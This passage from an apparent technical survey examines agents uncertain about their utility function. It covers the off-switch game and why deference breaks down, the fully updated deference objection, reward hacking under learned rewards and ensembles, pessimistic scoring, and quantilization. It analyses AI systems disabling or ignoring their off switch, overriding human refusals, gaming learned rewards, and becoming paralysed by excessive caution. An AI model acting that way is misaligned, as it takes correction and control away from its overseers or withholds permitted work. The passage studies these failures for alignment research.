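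The other missing fact is diminishing returns. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with some of each. Suppose the agent divides a budget between two candidate values, giving a share x to the first, which has probability p. If returns are linear, the average is px + (1 − p)(1 − x), and maximising it gives the whole budget to the more likely value. If each value grows with the square root of its share, the best split has x/(1 − x) = (p/(1 − p))². A probability of 0.501 then gives the first value 50.2% of the budget, and a probability of 0.75 gives it 90%. Armstrong uses returns that diminish much more slowly, so that the nth turn in a square is worth 1/(log n + 1), and finds that the robot keeps returning to both squares forever, whatever the probabilities.

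This protection fails if only some of the candidates have diminishing returns, because a small probability on a linear function is then enough to dominate the behaviour of an agent with large resources. Suppose one candidate has probability 0.9 and grows as the square root of the budget spent on it, while another has probability 0.1 and grows linearly. The agent funds the first candidate until one more unit would add less than 0.1 to the average, which happens at about 20 units, and spends the rest on the second. With a budget of a million units, the first candidate gets about 0.002%.

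Armstrong also considers gains from compromise. If a square scores 0.7 under the more likely function and 0.5 under the other, the robot prefers it to L because it averages 0.6. If a square scores 1.5 under the more likely function and −0.1 under the other, it averages 0.7, so the robot goes there even though the result is bad under the other function. The harm done by a wrong belief therefore depends on whether good compromises exist.

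Armstrong thinks the hardest condition to secure is that the right function is among the candidates and carries no penalty. Learning methods usually favour simple functions. If V takes 20 more bits to describe than a proxy does, and each bit halves the prior probability, V starts at odds of about a million to one against. But if V correctly predicts that raters will prefer one answer 75% of the time, where the proxy predicts an even chance, each such comparison supplies about 0.19 bits of evidence for V on average, so about 106 of them would make the odds even. If the training data contains no comparison on which the functions disagree, the odds stay the same.

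### Asking before acting

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and this included his food and his daughter. Van Roy observes that a genie aware of its uncertainty about the king's wishes could have first asked whether he meant to include food. An agent that can ask questions can update its posterior from the answers, so it no longer reduces to a maximiser of Ū.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game models this with a robot and a human. The robot can carry out an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. Both receive the action's true value V if the robot carries it out and 0 if the robot is switched off, but only the human knows V.

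Suppose the robot believes that V is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if the human lets the action proceed exactly when it is good.

A robot that could not ask would stop and lose the chance to take a good action. Asking is worth 6 more than stopping and 8 more than acting.

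The same reasoning applies to any belief about V. If the robot waits for a reliable human, who allows the action when V is positive and stops it when V is negative, the expected value is E[max(V, 0)]. If the robot decides alone, it has to choose without knowing V, so the best expected value it can get is max(E[V], 0). The first value is never smaller than the second, and it is larger whenever the robot thinks V could be either positive or negative. So the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working even if it is 99% sure that the action is good, although the reason gets weaker as its confidence rises.

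This depends on the human's decision carrying information about V. If a coin toss decided whether the switch was pressed, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[V], which is never more than the better of acting and stopping. A human who sometimes makes mistakes falls between a perfect judge and a coin toss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school. The car has fairly reliable information about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be a mistake to let the toddler switch the car off.

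They derive a formula for a normally distributed belief about V with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let π(V) be the probability that the human lets an action of value V proceed. The robot's incentive to wait is

σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The second term is the expected loss if the human overruled the robot at random. The first grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how sharply the human's decision responds to V. Suppose μ is 1 and the human lets an action proceed with probability 1/(1 + exp(−V)), so that she errs mostly on trivial matters. With a σ of 3, the robot gains about 0.6 by waiting. With a σ of 1, it would lose about 0.1 by waiting, so it prefers to act. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's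 choice depends on only five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the true posterior. If a designer makes it more uncertain than the evidence warrants so that it always waits, it becomes less useful. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, because it loses the ability to tell which one is worth proposing.

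### When deferring stops paying

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) identifies three conditions behind the result: the agent must maximise expected utility, it must be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the human's answer must reveal her actual preferences.

The first two come from I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. Some other decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes, and agents that follow them sometimes avoid information because it might mislead them. A designer could want such an agent for its caution. Exact Bayesian updating is intractable in general, so real agents approximate it, and a sensible agent will realise that its updating might go wrong. Neth points out that if there is any probability of this, however small, there is some situation in which the agent should refuse free information. He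 leaves open how common such situations are.

The third condition is easier to put numbers on. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and believes that her utility from it is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice's answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, because she misspoke or doesn't know her own mind, asking is worth

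0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, and Rob then books without asking. In the earlier example, where V is +10 or −20, asking is worth 6 − 14ε and beats stopping until ε reaches 43%. Deference is therefore less robust to error when the agent is confident than when it is in real doubt. Neth notes that for any error rate above zero, some sufficiently confident prior will make Rob stop deferring.

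Good's theorem still holds in the hotel example because it is about learning, whereas deferring also binds Rob to Alice's answer. If Rob could hear the answer and then decide, listening would not lower his expected utility. But with an error rate of 2%, he would book even after a refusal, since the booking would still be worth about 2.8 on average. Neth calls it cold comfort to have an agent that listens and then does as it likes.

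This is sensible from Rob's point of view, and also from Alice's if Rob's prior is sound. But uncertainty was supposed to spare the designer from specifying the right utility function, and Neth argues that specifying the right prior over utility functions is presumably just as hard. A mistake may also be irreversible. In an example Neth takes from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, an AI system has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A confident system would carry out the plan without asking.

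An agent may not defer even to a perfectly rational human if each knows something the other doesn't. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an agent has obtained code to delete some files. The code works on either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the human's operating system, but not both. The agent knows which version the code is for, and the human knows which version she runs. Code for version 2.0 would crash a machine running 1.0. If the agent always asks before running the code, her best policy is to refuse on 1.0 and approve on 2.0, but this also blocks 1.0 code on the machine where it would work. The agent can serve her better by running some code without asking. Letting the human see the code would remove this problem, but an overseer of a capable system will often be unable to check everything the system knows.

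### Learning the wrong target

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limitation of their game, that the human is the robot's only source of information about V. A robot with another source might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky bases his main objection on this possibility.

He places a third function, T, between V and U. T is the formal target specified by the designers' definition or learning procedure, and U is the agent's current estimate of T. Designers hope that where U is a poor guide to V, the agent will also be unsure of T, and so will hold back or ask. But the agent's evidence is about T, so learning moves U towards T and shrinks the agent's uncertainty without changing any difference between T and V.

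In Yudkowsky's example, the designers define human values by reference to human brains in some particular way. While the agent knows little about brains, it treats what people do and say as evidence about T, so it takes notice when they object to its killing the cat. Later it scans a brain in detail and works out T exactly. T turns out to be highest when the agent feeds people heroin, because that is what their brains most want under the designers' definition. People shout at it to stop, but it carries on because the shouting gives it no new information about T. The definition was wrong from the start, and only the agent's ignorance had prevented the worst consequences.

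The off-switch game gives the same result. If the robot is certain that its target gives an action a value of 10, and the human wrongly presses the switch 1% of the time, waiting for her is worth 9.9, so the robot expects more value from bypassing her. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that the agent could plan from the beginning to learn its target by observing people and then stop deferring to them. The designers can truthfully tell it that they know more about the target than it does, but that gives it more reason to study them than to obey them.

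Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a lay account of the dispute, describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't quite sure which colour that is. Its uncertainty about human preferences gives it a reason to ask people about the colour, but it is already certain about making paperclips.

Reward learning provides a case in which T and V differ in a known way. Van Roy describes a common method that shows people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and assumes that they prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. But people also prefer clips in which the agent gets closer to a reward it has not yet reached, so the method mistakenly assigns a reward to the intermediate step. In an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs a ladder on the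 way to a key, an agent trained this way stopped at the top of the ladder. More choices of the same kind would only strengthen the mistaken inference that climbing the ladder was the goal.

Van Roy gives a small model in which the damage is severe. An agent starts in a common state worth 0, passes through a stepping stone worth −1, and reaches a goal worth 100, after which it returns to the start and needs about 100 steps to leave. The best policy averages about 1 per step. If the learned function assigns 5 to the stepping stone, staying there scores 5 per step, while going on to the goal scores only about 1. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone forever, at a true value of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

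One response to Yudkowsky is to choose a target that the agent can never become certain about. He replies that if no evidence could settle the question, a human shouting "Stop!" is not evidence either, and the agent will ignore it. The agent again has a fixed posterior and maximises one averaged function. Another response is to keep the uncertainty broad and score each action by how bad it might plausibly be. Yudkowsky expects that an agent cautious enough to be safe in this way would hardly ever act, and that frustrated programmers would switch off its caution in cases that looked safe.

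Shah does not find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling. He thinks maximising expected utility is fine if the agent's distribution over utility functions includes the right one and the agent interprets the evidence about it correctly. Such an agent might eventually refuse to be switched off, but by then it would know what people want and would be refusing for their sake. A related defence is that it is unreasonable to ask a good reasoner to defer permanently, because it will sooner or later notice when its overseers are confused.

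He also defends reward uncertainty as a practical design, because replacing one reward function with a distribution is a small change to the code and leads the agent to ask before acting without being programmed to. He grants that it makes a difference only while there is something left to learn. He suspects that explicit risk aversion is unnecessary in principle, though it might be worth adding as a safety margin. He thinks the harder problem is that researchers would not know how to make a neural network reason correctly about its uncertainty, even if they knew exactly how it should.

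Shah's defence and Yudkowsky's objection are logically compatible. An agent that has learned T can safely stop deferring if T equals V, but not otherwise. Shah and Yudkowsky disagree about how much to worry that T and V will differ. The off-switch theorem cannot settle this disagreement, because it assumes that the robot's target and the human's utility are the same function. The Montezuma's Revenge example is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since a reasonable model of human choice produced a wrong target in a simple game. But people noticed the agent standing on the ladder, and Van Roy describes a corrected model of choice that accounts for future rewards. People can make such corrections as long as those who see the mistake can still change the target.

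## Penalising doubt about the utility function

An agent that maximises its posterior mean utility ranks two actions equally if their means are equal, even if it is much less certain about one of them. A pessimistic agent scores the less certain action lower. This can protect the agent when its posterior is wrong, but it also leads the agent to refuse good actions just because they are unfamiliar.

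### Three pessimistic scores

Let s(a) be the posterior mean of the true value of action a, and d(a) its posterior standard deviation. Designers mostly use one of three scores:

- **Penalised mean:** s(a) − c·d(a), where the designer chooses the multiple c.
- **Lower confidence bound:** the highest number L such that V(a) is at least L with a chosen probability, such as 95%.
- **Worst case:** the lowest of V₁(a), V₂(a) and so on, where the Vᵢ are the utility functions the agent considers possible.

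With a normal posterior, a lower confidence bound is a penalised mean, because the 95% bound lies 1.64 standard deviations below the mean. With other posteriors, the two can differ widely. Suppose action A is certainly worth 1, while action B is worth 12 with probability 0.99 and −990 with probability 0.01, depending on which utility function is correct.

| Score | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
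| Posterior mean | 1 | 1.98 | B |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1 | −97.7 | A |
| 95% lower bound | 1 | 12 | B |
| 99.9% lower bound | 1 | −990 | A |
| Worst case | 1 | −990 | A |

The 95% bound makes B look better than its mean does, because the bound doesn't cover a disaster with a probability of 1%. The worst case ignores probabilities and would reject B even if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion. The penalised mean counts good surprises as doubt. An action worth 1 with probability 0.99 and 1,003 with probability 0.01 is never worse than A, but its penalised score is −88.7.

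A softer rule lies between the mean and the worst case. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) starts from a reward model that outputs a probability distribution instead of a single score, and uses KL-robust optimisation as one way to derive an adjusted score. In the standard form of that calculation, an imaginary adversary replaces the posterior with a more pessimistic distribution, chosen to minimise the expected value of V(a) plus t times the KL divergence from the posterior. The resulting score is −t ln E[exp(−V(a)/t)], which approaches the posterior mean when t is large and the worst case when t is close to zero. For a normal posterior with mean s(a) and standard deviation d(a), the score equals s(a) − d(a)²/(2t), which penalises the variance.

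### Protection against a wrong posterior

If the posterior is correct, no rule does better on average than maximising the posterior mean, so the case for a penalty depends on the posterior being wrong. The earlier example of ten actions, five reliable ones worth 10 and five very noisy ones worth −20, shows how much a penalty can help. The table gives the probability that an agent with the same prior as before picks a bad action.

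| Noise the agent assumes for the bad actions | Posterior mean | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (correct) | 0.3% | practically 0% |
| 50 | 53% | 6% |
| 20 | 86% | 76% |

The penalty prevents most of the bad choices when the agent underestimates the noise by half, but hardly helps when the agent underestimates it by a factor of five. The penalty is a multiple of the agent's own doubt, which in the second case is far too small.

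### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, derive the agent's doubt from the reward function that the designer wrote. A designer usually has certain settings in mind and checks that the reward produces good behaviour there. They therefore treat the written reward U as evidence about the intended reward V, not as its definition. Their model assumes that a designer who wants V is more likely to write U if U leads to good behaviour in the training setting:

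P(U | V) ∝ exp(β × average V of the behaviour that U produces in training)

A larger β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(V | U) ∝ P(V) × exp(β × average V of the behaviour that U produces in training) / Z(V)

Z(V) adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

Suppose a robot can reach its target by going across some grass or around it. The designer can write a reward that sends it either way, and she writes the one that sends it around. One candidate V rates going around 2 points higher, and another rates going across 2 points higher. With β = 1, her choice favours the first candidate by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. Two other candidates differ only in how they rate lava. If the training map has no lava, these two agree on the rating of every reward she could have written, so her choice leaves their prior odds unchanged.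 The robot therefore remains unsure about lava even though it is now fairly sure about grass.

Computing Z(V) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either with a sample of rewards or by treating the behaviour that U produces as if an expert had demonstrated it β times. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, likewise needs only a prior over true rewards and a feasible approximation to the posterior.

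The robot then samples candidates from the posterior and chooses a path by its worst case. It can take the minimum over candidates once for the whole path or separately at every step. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, because a different candidate can supply the lowest value each time, but it worked substantially better in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the step-by-step version only needs some sampled candidate to give a low value to each type of terrain, whereas the whole-path version needs a single candidate that gives a low value to all of them.

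Worst-case planning also requires a reference point. Adding a constant to one candidate utility function doesn't affect the choice of an agent that averages over the candidates, but it can change the choice of one that plans for the worst case. In the two-action example, measuring every value relative to B makes B worth 0 under both functions and A worth −11 or +991. A's worst case is now −11, so the agent picks B, although neither function's ranking of the actions has changed. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with a baseline among the ways to compute a risk-averse policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results by comparing each path with the average features the robot met in training. They suspect that this worked because the test maps resembled the training map, and that another reference point would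 work better in other situations.

The experiments on inverse reward design used a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, and the measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain. In another, two sensors agreed throughout training, but at test time one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. In both versions, the robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. With the conflicting sensors, it headed for a target that both sensors registered as the target.

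A harder version removed the terrain indicators and gave the robot 50 numbers for each square. The simulated designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, but none of lava. The robot still mostly avoided lava. All methods did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and then rewarded the labels. If a classifier mistakes 5% of lava squares for targets, it will make at least one such mistake on 64% of maps with 20 lava squares, and one can be enough to attract the robot.

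These results depend on a model of designers that the experiments did not test on people. In the simple versions, the program chose the written reward at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the true reward must be among the candidates, or close to one of them. If the robot saw each square only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear function of those values would represent what the designer wanted.

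### Ensembles of reward models

*RewardUQ* (2026) calls ensembles the predominant way to estimate doubt about the reward for language models. An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately on the same task, and in the simplest ensembles the models differ only in their random seeds. The paper also lists alternatives, such as training one model to predict both a mean and a variance for the reward.

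An ensemble can help even without pessimism, because averaging reduces independent errors. If five scores for an action each have an error with standard deviation 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.45. The lowest of the five is on average 1.16 below the truth, with a standard deviation of 0.67. When the scores are equally noisy for all actions, the shift of 1.16 is the same for each and does not affect the ranking, but the larger standard deviation makes the lowest score rank them less accurately than the average does. Pessimism helps when the noise differs between actions. In the ten-action example, without a prior, averaging five scores lowers the chance of a bad choice from 90% to 75%, and taking the lowest of five lowers it to about 4%.

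Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the proxies' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Their gold model, which they used in place of V, had 7 billion parameters, and their language model had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same 46,000 prompts, and in most tests each proxy had 44 million parameters. In some runs they reversed 25% of the gold model's judgements to imitate disagreement between human raters.

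With clean labels and best-of-n up to 12,500, all three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model, and plain averaging was enough for most of that gain. With reversed labels, the gain was up to about 75%, and the average eventually over-optimised while the two pessimistic rules did not. This fits the calculation above if label noise makes some responses' scores much less reliable than others'.

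Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. With reversed labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when the language model was trained on the ensemble's average score, but only about 20% when the variance penalty was added. The penalty therefore kept the language model away from responses that the reward models disagreed about.

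*Helping or Herding?* reached a less favourable conclusion with labels from human raters. Its ensembles each combined five models from the seed experiments described earlier. Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, so the lowest score in an ensemble could be meaningless. This is the reference-point problem in a learned model, and the researchers addressed it by training the models so that each pair of scores added up to nearly zero.

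One experiment used best-of-n to select summaries of Reddit posts, then measured how often a larger reward model scored them higher than responses from the original language model. Summaries selected using a single reward model with 3 billion parameters scored higher 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they differed in fine-tuning seed and 90% when they differed in pretraining seed. The choice of rule for combining scores mattered little. The average was usually the best rule or close to it, taking the lowest score was generally worse, and the pessimistic rules had a slight lead only for smaller reward models on the summarisation task.

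The larger judge was trained on the same human comparisons, so it could share their faults. A second judge, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, also rated the ensembles higher, but its ratings showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds failed to catch some errors. About 8% of responses in the training data for a helpful assistant were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest sequence of text they shared with the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models overrated these features, so no rule based on disagreement could penalise them. *Helping or Herding?* argues that this happens because an ensemble's members disagree about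 familiar responses of similar quality, but can all extrapolate the same trend far from the training data.

### Measuring doubt by distance

Later work tries to detect unfamiliar responses directly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a worst-case penalty for a reward that is a weighted sum of features h. If the weights are wrong by Δ, the score is wrong by Δ·h. Let Σ be the covariance of the features among responses from the fine-tuned model, and suppose the weight errors satisfy ΔᵀΣΔ ≤ B, which keeps the errors small on familiar responses. The lowest possible score is then

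U(a) − √B × √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h)

The last square root measures how far the response is from familiar ones, in units of their normal variation. If the features are uncorrelated, a response three standard deviations from the mean on one feature gets a penalty of 3√B. This penalty applies even if all the reward models agree, so it could discourage excessive lists when an ensemble could not. It would also discourage an unusually good answer that looked equally unfamiliar.

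Distance-based methods also avoid running many models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that ensembles need extra memory and computation, even when their members share most of their parameters. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less of both, including one shared model with several scoring heads and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several models. Sharing more of the model reduces memory and computation, but the members probably also make more of the same errors.

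*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead uses calibrated uncertainty estimates. Its reward model predicts an interval for each reward, and the method adjusts these intervals on held-out data until they contain the correct value as often as intended. Such coverage guarantees ordinarily require new responses to resemble the held-out ones. Reinforcement learning shifts the language model's responses away from the held-out ones, so an interval that was wide enough at the start may be too narrow later.

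### When disagreement does not track error

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines the disagreement among five learned value estimates, σₘ, with the disagreement among raters, σₕ. An action with average estimate μ gets the score

μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

The main experiments use λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5. With these settings, an estimate of 10 stays at 10 if there is no disagreement and falls to 5 if σₘ and σₕ add up to 1. The formula fails for negative estimates because disagreement raises their scores. An action with an estimate of −10 and a total disagreement of 9 scores −1, so the agent prefers it to an action with the same estimate and no disagreement. Singha's proof that doubt lowers the score assumes that μ is positive.

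The method relies on an explicit assumption that measured doubt limits misspecification:

E|U − V| ≤ f(σₘ, σₕ)

Here f increases with both kinds of disagreement. The assumption is no longer useful whenever models and raters share an error. In Gans's example, they would all rate answer C as best. Making f(0, 0) large enough to cover the shared error would still satisfy the inequality, but low disagreement would then no longer indicate that an action is safe. The inequality also bounds only the expected error, so a search over many actions can find one whose error is far larger than expected. High disagreement doesn't always indicate danger either, since raters may differ over a matter of taste where no choice does harm.

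In Singha's smallest test, an agent on a 6 × 6 grid could earn 10 by reaching a goal or collect a deceptive reward of 4 from a trap. Each step cost 0.1, and an episode lasted at most 40 steps. Ordinary Q-learning visited the trap 16.2 times per episode, while the discounting agent almost never did. The discounting agent made 4 visits when it left out rater disagreement and 9 when it left out model disagreement. An agent that measured both kinds of disagreement but didn't discount for them still made 13.5 visits, so most of the reduction came from the discount.

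However, the simulated raters make the assumption true by design. One of the three has a noise of 1.0 at the trap and 0.2 elsewhere, so typical disagreement is nearly three times as large at the trap. The discounting agent's true return also averaged −4.0, which is the penalty for 40 steps without reaching the goal. Singha describes the agent as converging on the goal, but reaching it would have given a return of at least 6. An agent that paced back and forth at the start would have avoided the trap equally well.

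### Caution that grows with the search

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, proposes that an agent should demand more confidence the more options it searches. For 500,000 options, each with its own mean and standard deviation, he counts about a million uncertain quantities, so he ranks the options by their 99.9999% lower bounds. He leaves options that have no chance of winning out of the count, and expects it to be smaller where the uncertainties are related.

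The idea has a sound basis, because a lower bound at a level of 1 − 1/N subtracts nearly as much as the largest of N normal errors adds. For a million options, the largest error averages 4.86 standard deviations and the bound subtracts 4.75. The table tests this by giving the probability of a bad choice in the ten-action example and in longer lists with equal numbers of good and bad actions. It counts one uncertain quantity per option. The agent knows how noisy each score is but has no prior information about true values, so it takes the score as its posterior mean.

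| Number of actions | Highest mean | Fixed 90% bound | Bound at 1 − 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 94% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 10% |

Dearnaley's rising level of caution still works as the list grows, whereas a fixed level fails. He also claims that maximising the mean suffers from the optimizer's curse. This is true of the agent in the table but not in general, because if the posterior means are correct, the chosen option is worth its estimate on average. The agent in the table gets less than it expects because it treats all true values as equally likely beforehand, although none is above 10.

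Dearnaley illustrates his claim with a choice between a certain 1 and a gamble that he says averages about 2. The gamble pays 10,000,002 with a probability of 99% and −1,000,000,000 with a probability of 1%. It actually averages about −100,000, so an agent maximising the mean would reject it. Actions A and B above have the property he wanted, because B averages 1.98 and still carries a 1% risk of disaster. If that risk were 1.1%, B's average would fall below 1. An agent that can't estimate probabilities to within a tenth of a percentage point therefore has good reason not to rely on B's mean. This reason doesn't come from the number of options, since there are only two, but Dearnaley does allow other sources of uncertainty to raise the confidence level.

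If the posterior is correct, his rule can make the agent do worse when it has more options. Suppose one action is certainly worth 1 and all the others have a posterior mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. With ten options, the agent uses the 90% bound, which scores each uncertain action at 1.72, so it takes one of them and gets 3 on average. With a million options, the same actions score −1.75, so the agent takes the certain action and gets 1.

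### The price of caution

A worst-case agent that compares every action with doing nothing will act only if some action scores higher than doing nothing under every candidate utility function. If a good action has a 0.9 probability of doing so under each candidate, independently of the others, it will pass all ten of ten candidates 35% of the time, but all fifty of fifty only 0.5% of the time. Adding candidates to cover more possible errors therefore makes the agent act less often, and eventually almost never.

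The experiments show milder forms of this paralysis. When the starting state is the reference point, the Lavaland robot tends to stay where it is if its reward estimates vary widely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. Singha reports that agents with λ above 10 explored less and earned less reward. Inaction can also do harm, for example when a self-driving car stops on a motorway. A reference point that gives inaction a value of zero under every candidate utility function hides that harm.

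Another way to be cautious is to change the existing policy only slightly. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) studies how to assign treatments to people when a later trial must show that the new policy beats the existing one. It balances the expected improvement against its expected z-score, the estimated improvement divided by its standard error. The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the existing one, and shifts the probability of each treatment most where the expected benefit is large and the outcomes vary little. Raising the expected improvement beyond that point lowers the expected z-score.

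Shah thinks explicit risk aversion should be unnecessary in principle. This is true if the posterior is right, because the mean already weights every disaster by its probability. He concedes that risk aversion might still be worth adding as a safety margin, and the example with the underestimated noise supports this. The margin only helps if the agent knows roughly which of its estimates are unreliable.

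Shah and Dearnaley both expect a sensible agent to look for information before it takes a dangerous gamble. Dearnaley's example is an agent that has seen fire but never lava, and throws a twig into the lava from a safe distance. Whether an agent will do this depends on its scoring rule. Suppose a test could reveal which utility function is correct before the agent chooses between A and B. With the test, the agent gets a utility of 12 or 1, with an average of 11.89. An agent that maximises the mean would give up as much as 9.91 of utility for the test, and one that subtracts a standard deviation would give up about 9.80. A strict worst-case agent would give up nothing, because in the worst case the test leads it to choose A, which it would have chosen anyway.

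## Quantilization and other limits on action selection

Instead of correcting the scores, a designer can limit how the agent selects actions. For a chosen fraction q and a trusted base distribution D, such as human behaviour, a q-quantilizer works as follows:

1. Rank the possible actions by U, highest first.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the actions' probabilities under D, until the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, count only the part of its probability that fits.
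3. Pick one of the counted actions at random, in proportion to its counted probability.

With q = 1, the agent simply imitates D. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches argmax over the actions that D can produce.

In Gans's three-answer example, a 0.5-quantilizer takes all of answer C's 2% and then 48 of answer A's 49 percentage points, so it gives C 4% of the time and A 96% of the time. Its average true value V is 0.88, compared with 0.743 for D and 0.4 for argmax. For any q between 0.02 and 0.51, the average is 0.9 − 0.01/q, so a quantilizer does worse than D when q is below about 0.064.

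Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* lists her first post on it under September 2015. MIRI's *New paper* describes it as a formal version of satisficing, which means looking for a good enough action instead of the best one.

### The bound on hidden cost

Let c(a) be the harm from action a that U leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes a.

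1. An action that the quantilizer counts in full has Q(a) = D(a)/q. An action counted in part has less than that, and a discarded action has zero. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
2. Multiply both sides by c(a), which is allowed because c(a) is not negative, and add up over all actions. This gives E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c]/q.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden harm of D, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If sampling from D causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000. These bounds hold even if nobody knows which actions cause the disaster or why U does not account for it.

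The same inequality also limits how often a quantilizer chooses rare but useful plans. If a brilliant plan has a one-in-a-million chance under D, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses it with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per decision. To choose such a plan regularly, an agent needs a q of around one in a million, and then the bound no longer excludes the disaster.

### Taylor's optimality theorem

Taylor also proved that no other rule has a better guarantee under the same assumptions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the proof and extends the result.

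Suppose V = U − c, and the designer knows only that c is never negative and averages at most k under D. Take any rule that chooses action a with probability S(a), and let t be the largest value of S(a)/D(a). In the worst case, the action with that largest ratio costs k/D(a) and every other action costs nothing. The average cost is then k under D, but S(a) × k/D(a) = tk under the rule. By the argument in the previous section, the average cost under the rule cannot exceed tk, so the worst case is exactly tk.

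Among rules with the same t, the one with the highest average U has the best guarantee. To find it, give the top-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, t × D(a), then do the same for the next, and continue until the probabilities sum to one. The result is a quantilizer with q = 1/t, and its guarantee is

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q

The table shows this guarantee when scores under D are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and k is 0.01.

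| q | Average U | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.6 |

The guarantee peaks when q is near 0.026. Below that, average U rises slowly while the possible cost grows in proportion to 1/q.

The theorem does not protect a rule that takes an action D never takes, because that action's hidden loss could be any size. Carey points out that this excludes many schemes that mix imitation with optimisation. For example, an agent that picks the action with the highest weighted sum of U and log D(a) still puts all its probability on one action. If actions vary continuously, each one has zero probability under D, so the possible loss has no limit, which is why the guarantee requires random choice.

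Nor may U underrate V by very much. If it can do so by up to m, a designer can add m to every score, which makes the hidden cost non-negative and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the average hidden cost under D can then be as high as k + m, and Carey's version of the guarantee becomes

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − m(1 − q)/q

With m = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the new term lowers the guarantee by 9.9, more than any gain in the table.

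### Decisions with many steps

The bound applies to a single choice. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.1. Each step can multiply the probability of an action by 10, so a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under D.

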